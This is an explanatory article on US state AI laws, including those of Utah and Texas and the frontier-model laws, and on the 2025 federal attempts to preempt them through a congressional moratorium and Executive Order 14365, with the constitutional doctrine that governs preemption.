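# US state AI laws and the federal effort to stop them, 2025 to 2026

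## Who can make AI law in the United States, and what the states had passed by the end of 2025

Both the federal government and the states can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States, but the states did nearly all of it up to the end of 2025. By then Congress had passed no general AI law, while state legislatures had passed well over a hundred laws, on matters ranging from faked videos of election candidates to software that screens job applicants. On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to put financial pressure on states that keep them. The states kept legislating, and whether the president can stop them depends mostly on constitutional law that long predates AI.

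### When federal law overrides state law

Each state has a general power to govern, which lawyers call the police power, and uses it to protect health, safety and welfare. This is why state law largely governs professional licences, insurance, consumer fraud and most injury lawsuits. The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution lists, but its power over trade between the states is broad enough for Congress to regulate AI companies.

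When state law conflicts with valid federal law, federal law prevails under the Supremacy Clause. This clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to follow them. Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law on the same matter. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes the forms it takes.

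Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from making laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and in 1992 the Supreme Court relied on that provision to stop a state from enforcing guidelines on fare advertising.

Conflict preemption does not require such a clause. It applies when nobody could obey both laws. For example, if federal law banned the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned the sale of those with less than 8%, no seller could comply with both, so the state law would fall. It also applies when a state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In the 1980s, a federal rule let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint so that airbags would be introduced gradually. A driver later sued Honda under state law for selling a car without an airbag. The Supreme Court rejected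 the claim in 2000 because a state duty to install airbags would have removed that choice.

Under field preemption, federal law occupies a whole subject, and even state rules that agree with it are invalid. Nuclear safety is the usual example. But a field can be narrower than it first appears. In 1983, the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until there was somewhere to put the spent fuel, because it accepted that the state's concern was economic and not about radiation.

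Federal laws also differ in how much room they leave for state law. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum, which overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. The federal gift card law, for example, overrides only inconsistent state laws, and it counts a state law as consistent if it protects customers better. Ceiling preemption sets a maximum, so states may not require more than the federal rule does. The Federal Meat Inspection Act forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that the act displaced California's rules for slaughterhouses, even though the slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets of rules. An AI company that wants a single national rulebook is asking for a ceiling, because a floor would let states keep stricter laws.

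Congress can limit either kind with a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law that the federal law leaves alone. These clauses do not always protect state claims. The car safety statute had one that preserved liability in ordinary injury suits, but the airbag claim still failed.

Congress also may not give orders to the states. It can regulate people and companies, so the Supreme Court requires a preemption clause to give private parties a right or impose a restriction on them. The airline clause reads like a command to state legislatures, but the Court accepts it because it effectively gives airlines a federal right to operate free of state rules on fares. A moratorium, meaning a fixed-term ban on passing or enforcing state AI laws, would presumably have to meet the same test.

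The general arguments over preemption long predate the debate about AI. Adkins and colleagues report that supporters cite the benefits of uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents argue that states can try different policies, that voters have more control over state government, and that state injury suits catch harms that federal regulators miss.

### Why an executive order is not enough

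For preemption, federal law includes statutes, treaties and the regulations agencies make under statutes. The airbag rule, for example, was a Department of Transportation regulation. But an agency can regulate, and so preempt, only where Congress has given it authority. Sehgal (2026), in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for Vermont legislators, applied this limit to the Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, which has no clear authority from Congress over the development of AI.

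As the law firm Steptoe explains in *Executive Order on AI*, an executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. On its own, it cannot preempt a state law. The president can tell the Attorney General to sue a state, but Trump's order gives the Justice Department no new legal powers, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy institute. The department's lawyers still have to show that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute or a valid regulation.

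A president's decisions can override state law when Congress has given the president the power to make them. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma. Congress had passed a statute that let the president add or lift sanctions on Burma as events required, and the Massachusetts law interfered with that power. Congress has given the president no comparable power over state AI laws.

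Congress has passed very little legislation on AI. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition*, named only one major federal law specifically about AI as of March 2026, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Anyone arguing that a state AI law conflicts with a federal statute must therefore usually rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

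Such arguments are hard to win, but not hopeless. The Supreme Court has often presumed that Congress does not mean to displace state laws on health and safety unless that purpose is "clear and manifest". It has applied the presumption unevenly, and in 2016 it seemed to drop it for express preemption clauses. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, however, want the Court to stop striking down state laws merely because they obstruct some broad federal purpose. That is still a minority view, but if more justices adopted it, challenging a state AI law without a federal AI statute would become even harder.

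### What the states had passed

Counts of state AI laws depend on what they include. Stateline's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump’s efforts to stop them* (2025) reports that 38 states adopted or enacted AI measures in 2025 alone. By July of that year, the Brennan Center had found more than 149 "key" laws passed since 2019 in at least 40 states, under both Republican and Democratic governments. Loeb & Loeb counted 44 states with at least one AI law. Critics call the result a patchwork of differing state laws that one company must obey at once. Most of the laws are narrow, however, and the main ones fall into five kinds.

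The most familiar state AI laws cover deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with software to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Many states restrict sexual deepfakes, and many restrict deepfakes of political candidates. South Dakota's first AI law, which a Democratic senator wrote and a Republican governor signed in 2025, prohibits using deepfakes to influence an election.

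Laws on automated decisions about people reach further into ordinary business because they cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The best known is Colorado's 2024 act, which aims to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system unlawfully treats or affects a protected group unequally. Illinois took a more modest approach. It amended its civil rights statute to cover employers' discriminatory use of AI, according to Schmidt in *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*.

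Chatbot laws mostly require companies to tell people they are talking to a machine, and some add duties when users may be vulnerable. Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in March 2025. A fourth group of laws governs the state's own use of AI. For instance, a Texas act of June 2025 bars public bodies from giving people a "social score" that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.

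The newest kind of law applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. These laws address catastrophes, such as an AI model helping cause dozens of deaths, while the other four kinds address harm to individual people.

Some state AI laws fall outside the scheme, such as those that protect performers against digital copies of their voice or likeness and those that regulate the algorithms that set rents and prices. The burden on companies also varies widely. A ban on election deepfakes mainly affects whoever makes or spreads the fake, while a law on automated decisions or frontier models can put continuing duties on a company whether or not anything has gone wrong. Those duties probably explain why the second group attracted most of the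 federal hostility.

### Utah: disclosure, and room to experiment

Republicans have also backed state AI laws, so the dispute is not simply between Democratic states and a Republican president. LegiScan's record for Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) shows two Republican sponsors and a House vote of 73 to 0. Utah became the first state with a major statute on private companies' use of AI when Governor Spencer Cox signed the bill on 13 March 2024, according to the National Law Review's *Utah Enacts First AI-Focused Consumer Protection Legislation in US* (2024).

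The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) built on existing consumer law. If a company's chatbot deceives a customer, the company cannot use the fact that the AI made the statement as a defense. A business covered by the state's consumer laws had to disclose that its chatbot was not human if a customer asked. Members of licensed occupations, such as nurses and accountants, had to disclose this before the conversation began, even if no one asked. The state's consumer protection division could impose fines of up to $2,500 for each violation.

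The other, more unusual half of the act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory", where a company can test an AI product under a temporary agreement with the state. The agreement limits the number and type of users and requires safeguards. In return, it may offer reduced fines or time to fix a problem before any penalty. It lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once for the same length of time. Every law that the agreement does not expressly waive still applies, and the office can remove a company at any time.

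The first such agreement went to ElizaChat, which The Enterprise's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs first regulatory mitigation agreement* describes as the developer of a mental wellness app that schools can offer to teenagers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* says that agreement and the office's talks with interested groups helped shape the 2025 law on mental health chatbots. Suppliers of these chatbots may not sell or share users' identifiable health information, and must label any advertising. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots*, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI before a user first gains access, again after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. A supplier gains a legal defence if it documents its safeguards, including testing and the role of licensed professionals in development.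 This is about as close as any state has come to the textbook case for letting states experiment, although the example involves only one product.

Utah also loosened its rules after a year. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), licensed professionals have to disclose AI use unprompted only in "high-risk" interactions. These collect sensitive data, such as health or financial records, or give advice a person might rely on for a significant decision. Other businesses have to disclose AI use only when a person clearly and unambiguously asks. The amendments also added a safe harbour, which protects a company from enforcement of the disclosure rules if its chatbot identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout it. Legislators extended the office and its laboratory, which would have expired in May 2025, until July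 2027.

### Texas: liability for what a company intends

Texas's bill began much closer to the Colorado model. The first draft, in December 2024, would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems extensively, but legislators cut it back, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* recounts. The final vote was 31 to 0 in the Senate and 121 to 17 in the House. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed the bill on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

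The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* applies to companies that build AI systems (developers) and companies that put them to use (deployers). Nearly all its prohibitions for private companies depend on intent. The act bars anyone from building or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. It also bars building or deploying one with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

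The intent requirement matters most in discrimination cases. Suppose a hiring tool rejects older applicants at a higher rate, although nobody at the company meant it to. Colorado's 2024 act imposed a duty of reasonable care, so the case there would depend on whether the company had done enough to prevent this. In Texas, the attorney general would have to show that the company intended to discriminate, and under the act a "disparate impact" (an unequal result) is not sufficient proof by itself. The applicant might still have a claim under older employment law. The Texas rule is easier for companies because those that mean no harm face little risk under it. Its weakness is that people worry most often about unintended harm from automated decisions.

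Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and only after giving the company 60 days to correct the problem. A company is also not liable if it discovers the violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while it substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Penalties are $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court considers impossible to cure, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

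Like Utah, Texas set up a test programme, usually called a sandbox. Companies can try out AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licences they would otherwise need, but they must still follow the act's core prohibitions and report to the state every quarter. Besides being banned from social scoring, state agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. They also may not use AI to identify individuals from biometric data or images gathered online without consent, if the gathering would infringe those individuals' rights.

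A section of the Texas act overrides every city and county rule on the use of AI, creating a single set of rules for the state, as the president would later seek to do for the whole country. When Governor Abbott signed the act, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws. In a message filed with the signed act, he wrote that he was signing because the outcome in Washington was unclear, and that if the moratorium became law, he would instruct state agencies to do what was necessary to protect their federal funding.

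## May to December 2025: Congress refuses to block state AI laws

Congress can preempt state AI laws in a way that the president cannot, and in 2025 Republican leaders twice asked it to do so. Both times they tried to attach the proposal to a large bill on another subject, and members of their own party helped defeat it.

### A ten-year moratorium in the budget bill

AI companies had asked the federal government to block state AI laws before Congress took up the idea. In March 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, urged the White House to preempt state laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

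House Republicans then added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the budget bill, the package of tax and spending cuts that Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". The moratorium included no federal rules to replace those laws. It covered any state law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, with a few exceptions, such as one for generally applicable laws. An ordinary fraud statute would have survived, but a law written for chatbots probably would not. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, compared this with the Airline Deregulation Act, which left the vast majority of state laws on aeroplanes alone. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that Public Citizen, a consumer group, calculated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws.

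Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill because it could pass through reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills, and a plain ban on state laws neither spends nor raises money. So the Senate version, which Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz of Texas released on 5 June, made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. It added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet networks, and required states that took the money to pause their AI laws.

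Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it applied to the programme's entire $42.45 billion. She pointed out that the states had been promised their shares but had not yet committed the money to broadband companies. On her reading, they could not do so until they certified that they would pause their AI laws, and the federal government could take back the money of any state that refused. Utah, for example, would have had to choose between $317 million and its chatbot disclosure law. Insurance Journal (2025) followed Cruz's reading in its report on the final vote. But Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, also listed the effect on existing BEAD money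 as a defect that the drafters should fix, so Cantwell's reading was at least plausible.

### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called it "far too blunt an instrument".

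Opponents of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, led the governors and defended states' right to regulate AI. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Garcia argued that without federal action the moratorium would leave AI companies with no rules or accountability (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

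Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy artists' voices. Critics said the exemptions were unreliable because even an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on 30 June, citing "problems with the language", and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. She argued that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes, while the states had acted.

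The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the provision shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep it.

This margin probably exaggerates the opposition. Cruz said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought it might have survived only hours earlier. With every Democrat opposed, four Republican votes were enough to delete the provision. Once the deal collapsed, its remaining supporters had little reason to cast an unpopular vote for a provision that would be deleted anyway.

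### The defence bill

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still proposed withholding federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. On 17 November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders wanted to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Legislators often attach unrelated measures to this bill because it is almost certain to pass.

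Scalise and Sacks led the effort, mainly to stop new rules in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Trump called for "one Federal Standard" the next day and warned that China would otherwise catch up. Two days after Scalise's announcement, the leaders had still not released details of the proposal, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal a "poison pill".

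Democrats again opposed the measure, as did several Republican lawmakers and governors (Neenan, 2025). On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, though he said leaders were looking for another. Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. The Senate passed the defence bill without preemption on 17 December.

Past cases help explain both failures. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, found that Congress usually preempts state law only when it supplies a federal rule instead. The deals tend to be bipartisan, and they become possible when an industry fears many state rules more than one federal rule. In the late 1980s, for instance, food manufacturers wanted to escape a growing number of state labelling laws. They got national labels, but Congress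 made the rules tough and let the states enforce them. The moratorium offered Democrats no comparable federal rules. Andy Jung, a lawyer who supports federal preemption, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation in June 2026 that the 99 to 1 vote had ended the momentum in Congress and that preemption would require compromise. Unlike the moratorium, the federal bills of 2026 propose national rules.

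### The case for one national rule, and what the patchwork costs

Supporters of a national rule first point to the cost of compliance. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argue that the strictest state law effectively binds any company that operates in all 50 states. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours preemption, cites differing requirements for disclosing training data. Colorado's act required developers to summarise the types of data used to train high-risk systems, while other states proposed different documents, some for the public and some only for regulators.

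Supporters also say that small firms suffer most. Kara Lowe, who runs a technology trade group in Kansas City, told S&P Global Market Intelligence (*Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork*, 2025) that the device maker Garmin has a whole team for data privacy and AI compliance, which most companies cannot afford. The argument is plausible because much of the cost of interpreting a law is the same for a firm of ten people as for one of ten thousand. But some state laws make allowances for small firms. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments.

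Several groups have tried to estimate the cost of state AI laws. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group founded by business and community leaders, estimated that the state's 2024 act would mean about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030. Its economists assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1% in six sectors, including finance and healthcare, and entered that figure into a commercial model of the economy. They chose the 1% figure rather than measuring it, partly because data were scarce and partly to show that even a small cost could do significant damage. They also mostly left out benefits to consumers.

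The institute's other main figure, a loss of 30,359 technology jobs, has a weaker basis. The economists started from a study of Europe's data protection law, which found that the average venture capital deal shrank by 39.6%. A similar fall in Colorado would have eliminated 764 jobs. They then assumed that the act would cut the whole technology sector's contribution to the state's growth by 40%, which made the loss about 40 times as large. *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece in The Colorado Sun, still repeated an estimate of 30,000 jobs at risk.

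Crenshaw and Richards extended the institute's work to the whole country and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. Their estimate assumes a 1% fall in productivity, which they describe as the institute's projection. But the institute presented it as a hypothetical case taken from the James Madison Institute, a think tank that had simply assumed the 1% for its home state of Florida.

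Another problem with using the Chamber's figure against a patchwork of state laws is that the figure estimates what would happen if Colorado's requirements applied everywhere. A single federal law with the same requirements would cost just as much, so the figure is an argument against strict rules, whether they come from Congress or the states.

The same objection applies to a European figure. The App Association (2025), a trade group for small technology companies, cites a finding that compliance makes up about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. The figure comes from a study, funded by the European Commission, of the European Union's proposed AI Act, a single law for the whole bloc. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), published by CEPS, the think tank that led the study, explains that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which CEPS took to be about a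 tenth of all AI systems, and only when a company already meets none of the requirements. The App Association acknowledges that the full cost of differing state laws "remains unclear".

California's estimate is more reliable because the state commissioned it for specific rules and its economists consulted the industry. They calculated that a company would need 240 to 360 hours of programming to meet the rules on automated decisions, which would cost $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. A risk assessment would take another 120 hours and cost $6,768. For all affected companies combined, the two requirements would cost about $1 billion in the first year and much less after that.

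*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that these figures are too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the hours, and most of their answers were higher, though he called all such estimates "heroic". He also used the state's own numbers to put the ten-year cost of the rules on automated decisions at $18 billion to $28 billion. This is hard to reconcile with the official annual costs he quotes, which add up to about $2 billion to $3 billion over ten years.

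None of these estimates isolates the cost of the differences between state laws. That would require comparing the cost of obeying several differing laws with the cost of obeying one equally strict law. Data privacy offers a rough guide, since twenty states had broad privacy laws by January 2026. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), national companies follow California's law and then have to reconcile twenty definitions of terms such as "sensitive data". Reconciling them is mostly legal work and probably costs much less than carrying out the duties the laws impose.

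The argument about China has less evidence. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that Chinese companies benefit from a single national framework, though it concedes that Beijing's approach is not light. But the American companies that compete most directly with China's best models are mostly large, and the article describes the patchwork as a "manageable cost of doing business" for technology giants. The argument is stronger for start-ups that might become serious competitors.

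### Do the state laws conflict?

Nobody appears to have published a count of state AI laws that conflict so directly that no company could obey both. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged the threat of conflicting state laws on model development "plausible, but unrealized". Most of the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 were narrow, and many placed few or no duties on companies. For example, sixteen states set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen funded research.

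The better-known state laws mostly add to one another rather than conflict, so a company can obey all of them, though this may be expensive. Utah requires most businesses to disclose a chatbot only when a customer asks, so a company that always discloses its chatbot will satisfy Utah and any stricter state. An employer that takes reasonable care to prevent discrimination, as Colorado's 2024 act required, does not break Texas's ban on intentional discrimination. Conflicts could arise as states pass more laws. Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges*, a commentary on a later round of state bills, called a true patchwork "perhaps even likely".

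A state law can also affect the whole country without conflicting with another state's law. In his testimony at the congressional hearing "AI at a Crossroads", Adam Thierer noted that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had himself asked Congress to preempt laws like the one his state had passed. Vermont's 2014 law on labels for genetically modified food is a precedent. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that preemption makes sense when a state's rule is unusual, badly designed and likely to become the national standard. They thought Colorado's act arguably met the first two conditions, but not the third. Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill, and Texas had narrowed its own.

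Their test may understate the influence of a large state, because a law can shape national practice even if no other state copies it. The extent of that influence depends on what the law regulates. An employer can follow Colorado's rules for jobs in Colorado and different rules elsewhere, but a frontier developer is unlikely to train a separate model for California. Fu and Phillips-Robins also find the case for federal rules strongest for model development, which serves a national market and raises national security questions.

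### The case for state rules

The best-supported argument for state laws is that Congress had little to replace them with. The Common Sense Institute, although critical of Colorado's act, counted more than 150 AI bills in the 2023 to 2025 Congress, none of which passed. The Take It Down Act, passed later, covers only intimate images. Blocking state laws would have left many uses of AI with no specific rules, though general laws on fraud and discrimination would still have applied.

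States also act faster, but acting quickly has drawbacks. Colorado passed its act in 2024, and in August 2025 its legislators postponed the start date from February to June 2026 because they could not agree on how to revise it. Companies therefore spent more than a year preparing for rules that might change.

Supporters also value the chance to experiment. Gabriel Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argues that independent legislatures will try ideas that a single regulator would miss, and that Congress should set a federal floor for the risks it is best placed to handle. Car emissions are one example of how this can work. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and when other states began to consider their own, carmakers asked for national standards. Congress overrode state emissions rules in 1967 but let California seek permission to keep stricter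 ones.

State experiments with AI laws had produced few results by the end of 2025. Utah had revised its disclosure rules after a year, but Colorado's act had not taken effect, so nobody could tell whether it would reduce discrimination or how much it would cost. That uncertainty weakens the case both for copying Colorado's act and for banning laws like it for ten years.

Many of the harms fall within areas that states have long governed. Fu and Phillips-Robins reported that 22 states passed laws in 2024 against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other sexual imagery made without consent, and 17 regulated AI in political advertising. A state can deal with a misleading election video or an unfair tenant-screening tool without setting policy for the whole industry. States are less suited to regulating a frontier model that could help someone build a weapon, since the victims might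 live anywhere. For those models, Fu and Phillips-Robins suggested that Congress start with federal rules on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, none of which the moratorium contained.

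## December 2025: what the president's order says and what it can do

Trump signed the order nine days after Republican leaders gave up on using the defence bill to block state AI laws. The order gives instructions only to federal officials, who are to sue states, withhold money from them and look for federal rules that might override state laws. It therefore did not block state AI laws itself, and Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticised the New York Times, CNN, CNBC, NBC and the Guardian for headlines saying that he had blocked them. Different law governs each of the three tools, and most of the tools are legally weak.

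### The text of the order

The order is just under 1,400 words long. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with three complaints about state AI laws. The first is that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The second is that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. Trump's example is Colorado's 2024 act, which he claims may "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The third is that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders and so interfere with interstate commerce.

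The order acknowledges that a national standard requires Congress. Until Congress passes one, federal officials are to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws, on this timetable:

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish a list of onerous laws, and of laws to refer to the task force | 11 March 2026 |
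| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice denying BEAD non-deployment funds to states with onerous laws | 11 March 2026 |
| 5(b) | All federal agencies | Decide whether they can put similar conditions on their discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
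| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 |
| 8 | The president's AI and science advisers | Draft a federal law that preempts conflicting state laws | None |

The Justice Department had created the task force by 9 January, according to a CBS News report cited in Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

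Under the order, a state AI law is onerous if it conflicts with the policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order contains no more precise test, so the Commerce Department has wide discretion over which laws to list. At a minimum, the department must identify laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information.

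A draft leaked in November had also attacked California's SB 53, which regulates frontier AI developers. It dismissed the law's concern with catastrophes as a "purely speculative suspicion", as quoted by MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. The final order does not mention SB 53. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) still thought the administration would probably target SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

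The White House also added exceptions for the bill that the president's advisers are to draft. The bill must not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The bill may also exempt other topics, which the order does not name. These exceptions limit only the draft bill, so the task force may still sue over a child safety law, and an agency may still withhold a grant because of one. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the order therefore broke the administration's promise to spare such laws.

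Some conservative commentators replied that federal agencies would leave child safety laws alone anyway. They may be right, but it is hard to say which laws count as child safety laws. California's law on companion chatbots, which are built to sustain a personal relationship with the user, has some provisions for children and others for everyone. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) reports that Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator who co-wrote the law, wondered whether the order covered it.

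### Lawsuits over interstate commerce

The order suggests two legal grounds for challenging a state law: that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations preempt it.

The commerce argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts have inferred from Congress's power over trade between the states. It bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Courts generally strike down state laws that openly favour local businesses. A law that treats all businesses alike is much harder to attack, because under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) it stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered that cantaloupes grown in the state also be packed there, which in practice protected its packing businesses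 from competition, and the Supreme Court struck down the order.

The most important recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which badly weakens Trump's complaint about laws that reach across state lines. California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever they were raised. Because California imports almost all its pork, producers in other states would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule, and the majority noted that virtually all state laws have effects in other states.

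The justices disagreed about the *Pike* test, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains that five of them thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Six thought courts could weigh such burdens against a law's benefits. But only four held both views, so California won. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who made the difference, accepted that the burden was substantial but thought no court could compare producers' costs with Californians' interest in keeping inhumane products out of their shops.

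An AI safety law would raise the same difficulty, since a judge would have to weigh compliance costs against a lower chance of disaster. Laws whose benefits are mainly financial, such as those on rent-setting algorithms, may be more vulnerable to the test because a judge could measure both their costs and their benefits in dollars.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, has made the fullest case for a challenge, in a paper titled *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). The paper points out that pork producers could comply by changing all their farms, running separate ones for California or no longer selling there. A small AI developer may have no such choice. If it releases a model for anyone to download, another company can use that model in New York, and the developer might then have duties under New York law even if it had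 prohibited use there. The paper also cites a 2025 federal appeals court decision that struck down a Minnesota law for controlling the price of insulin in sales outside the state.

Bullock considers the argument "legally dubious". Andreessen Horowitz claims that laws such as the RAISE Act are unlikely to make people much safer, but New York's legislature disagreed, and courts usually leave such judgements to legislatures. The argument also applies poorly to frontier laws. Small developers have the fewest ways to avoid a state's rules, but those laws mostly cover the largest companies. And unlike Minnesota's insulin law, a duty to publish a safety plan does not set the terms of a sale in another state.

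The legal argument against a patchwork of state laws would be stronger if states began to impose conflicting requirements. The Congressional Research Service notes that the pork decision left open how courts should treat such conflicts. But the best-known AI laws of 2025 did not impose conflicting requirements.

A victory could also cause problems for Republicans. Techdirt points out that a broad ruling against state regulation of interstate commerce could endanger many state internet laws, including Republican ones on age checks and how social media companies moderate posts.

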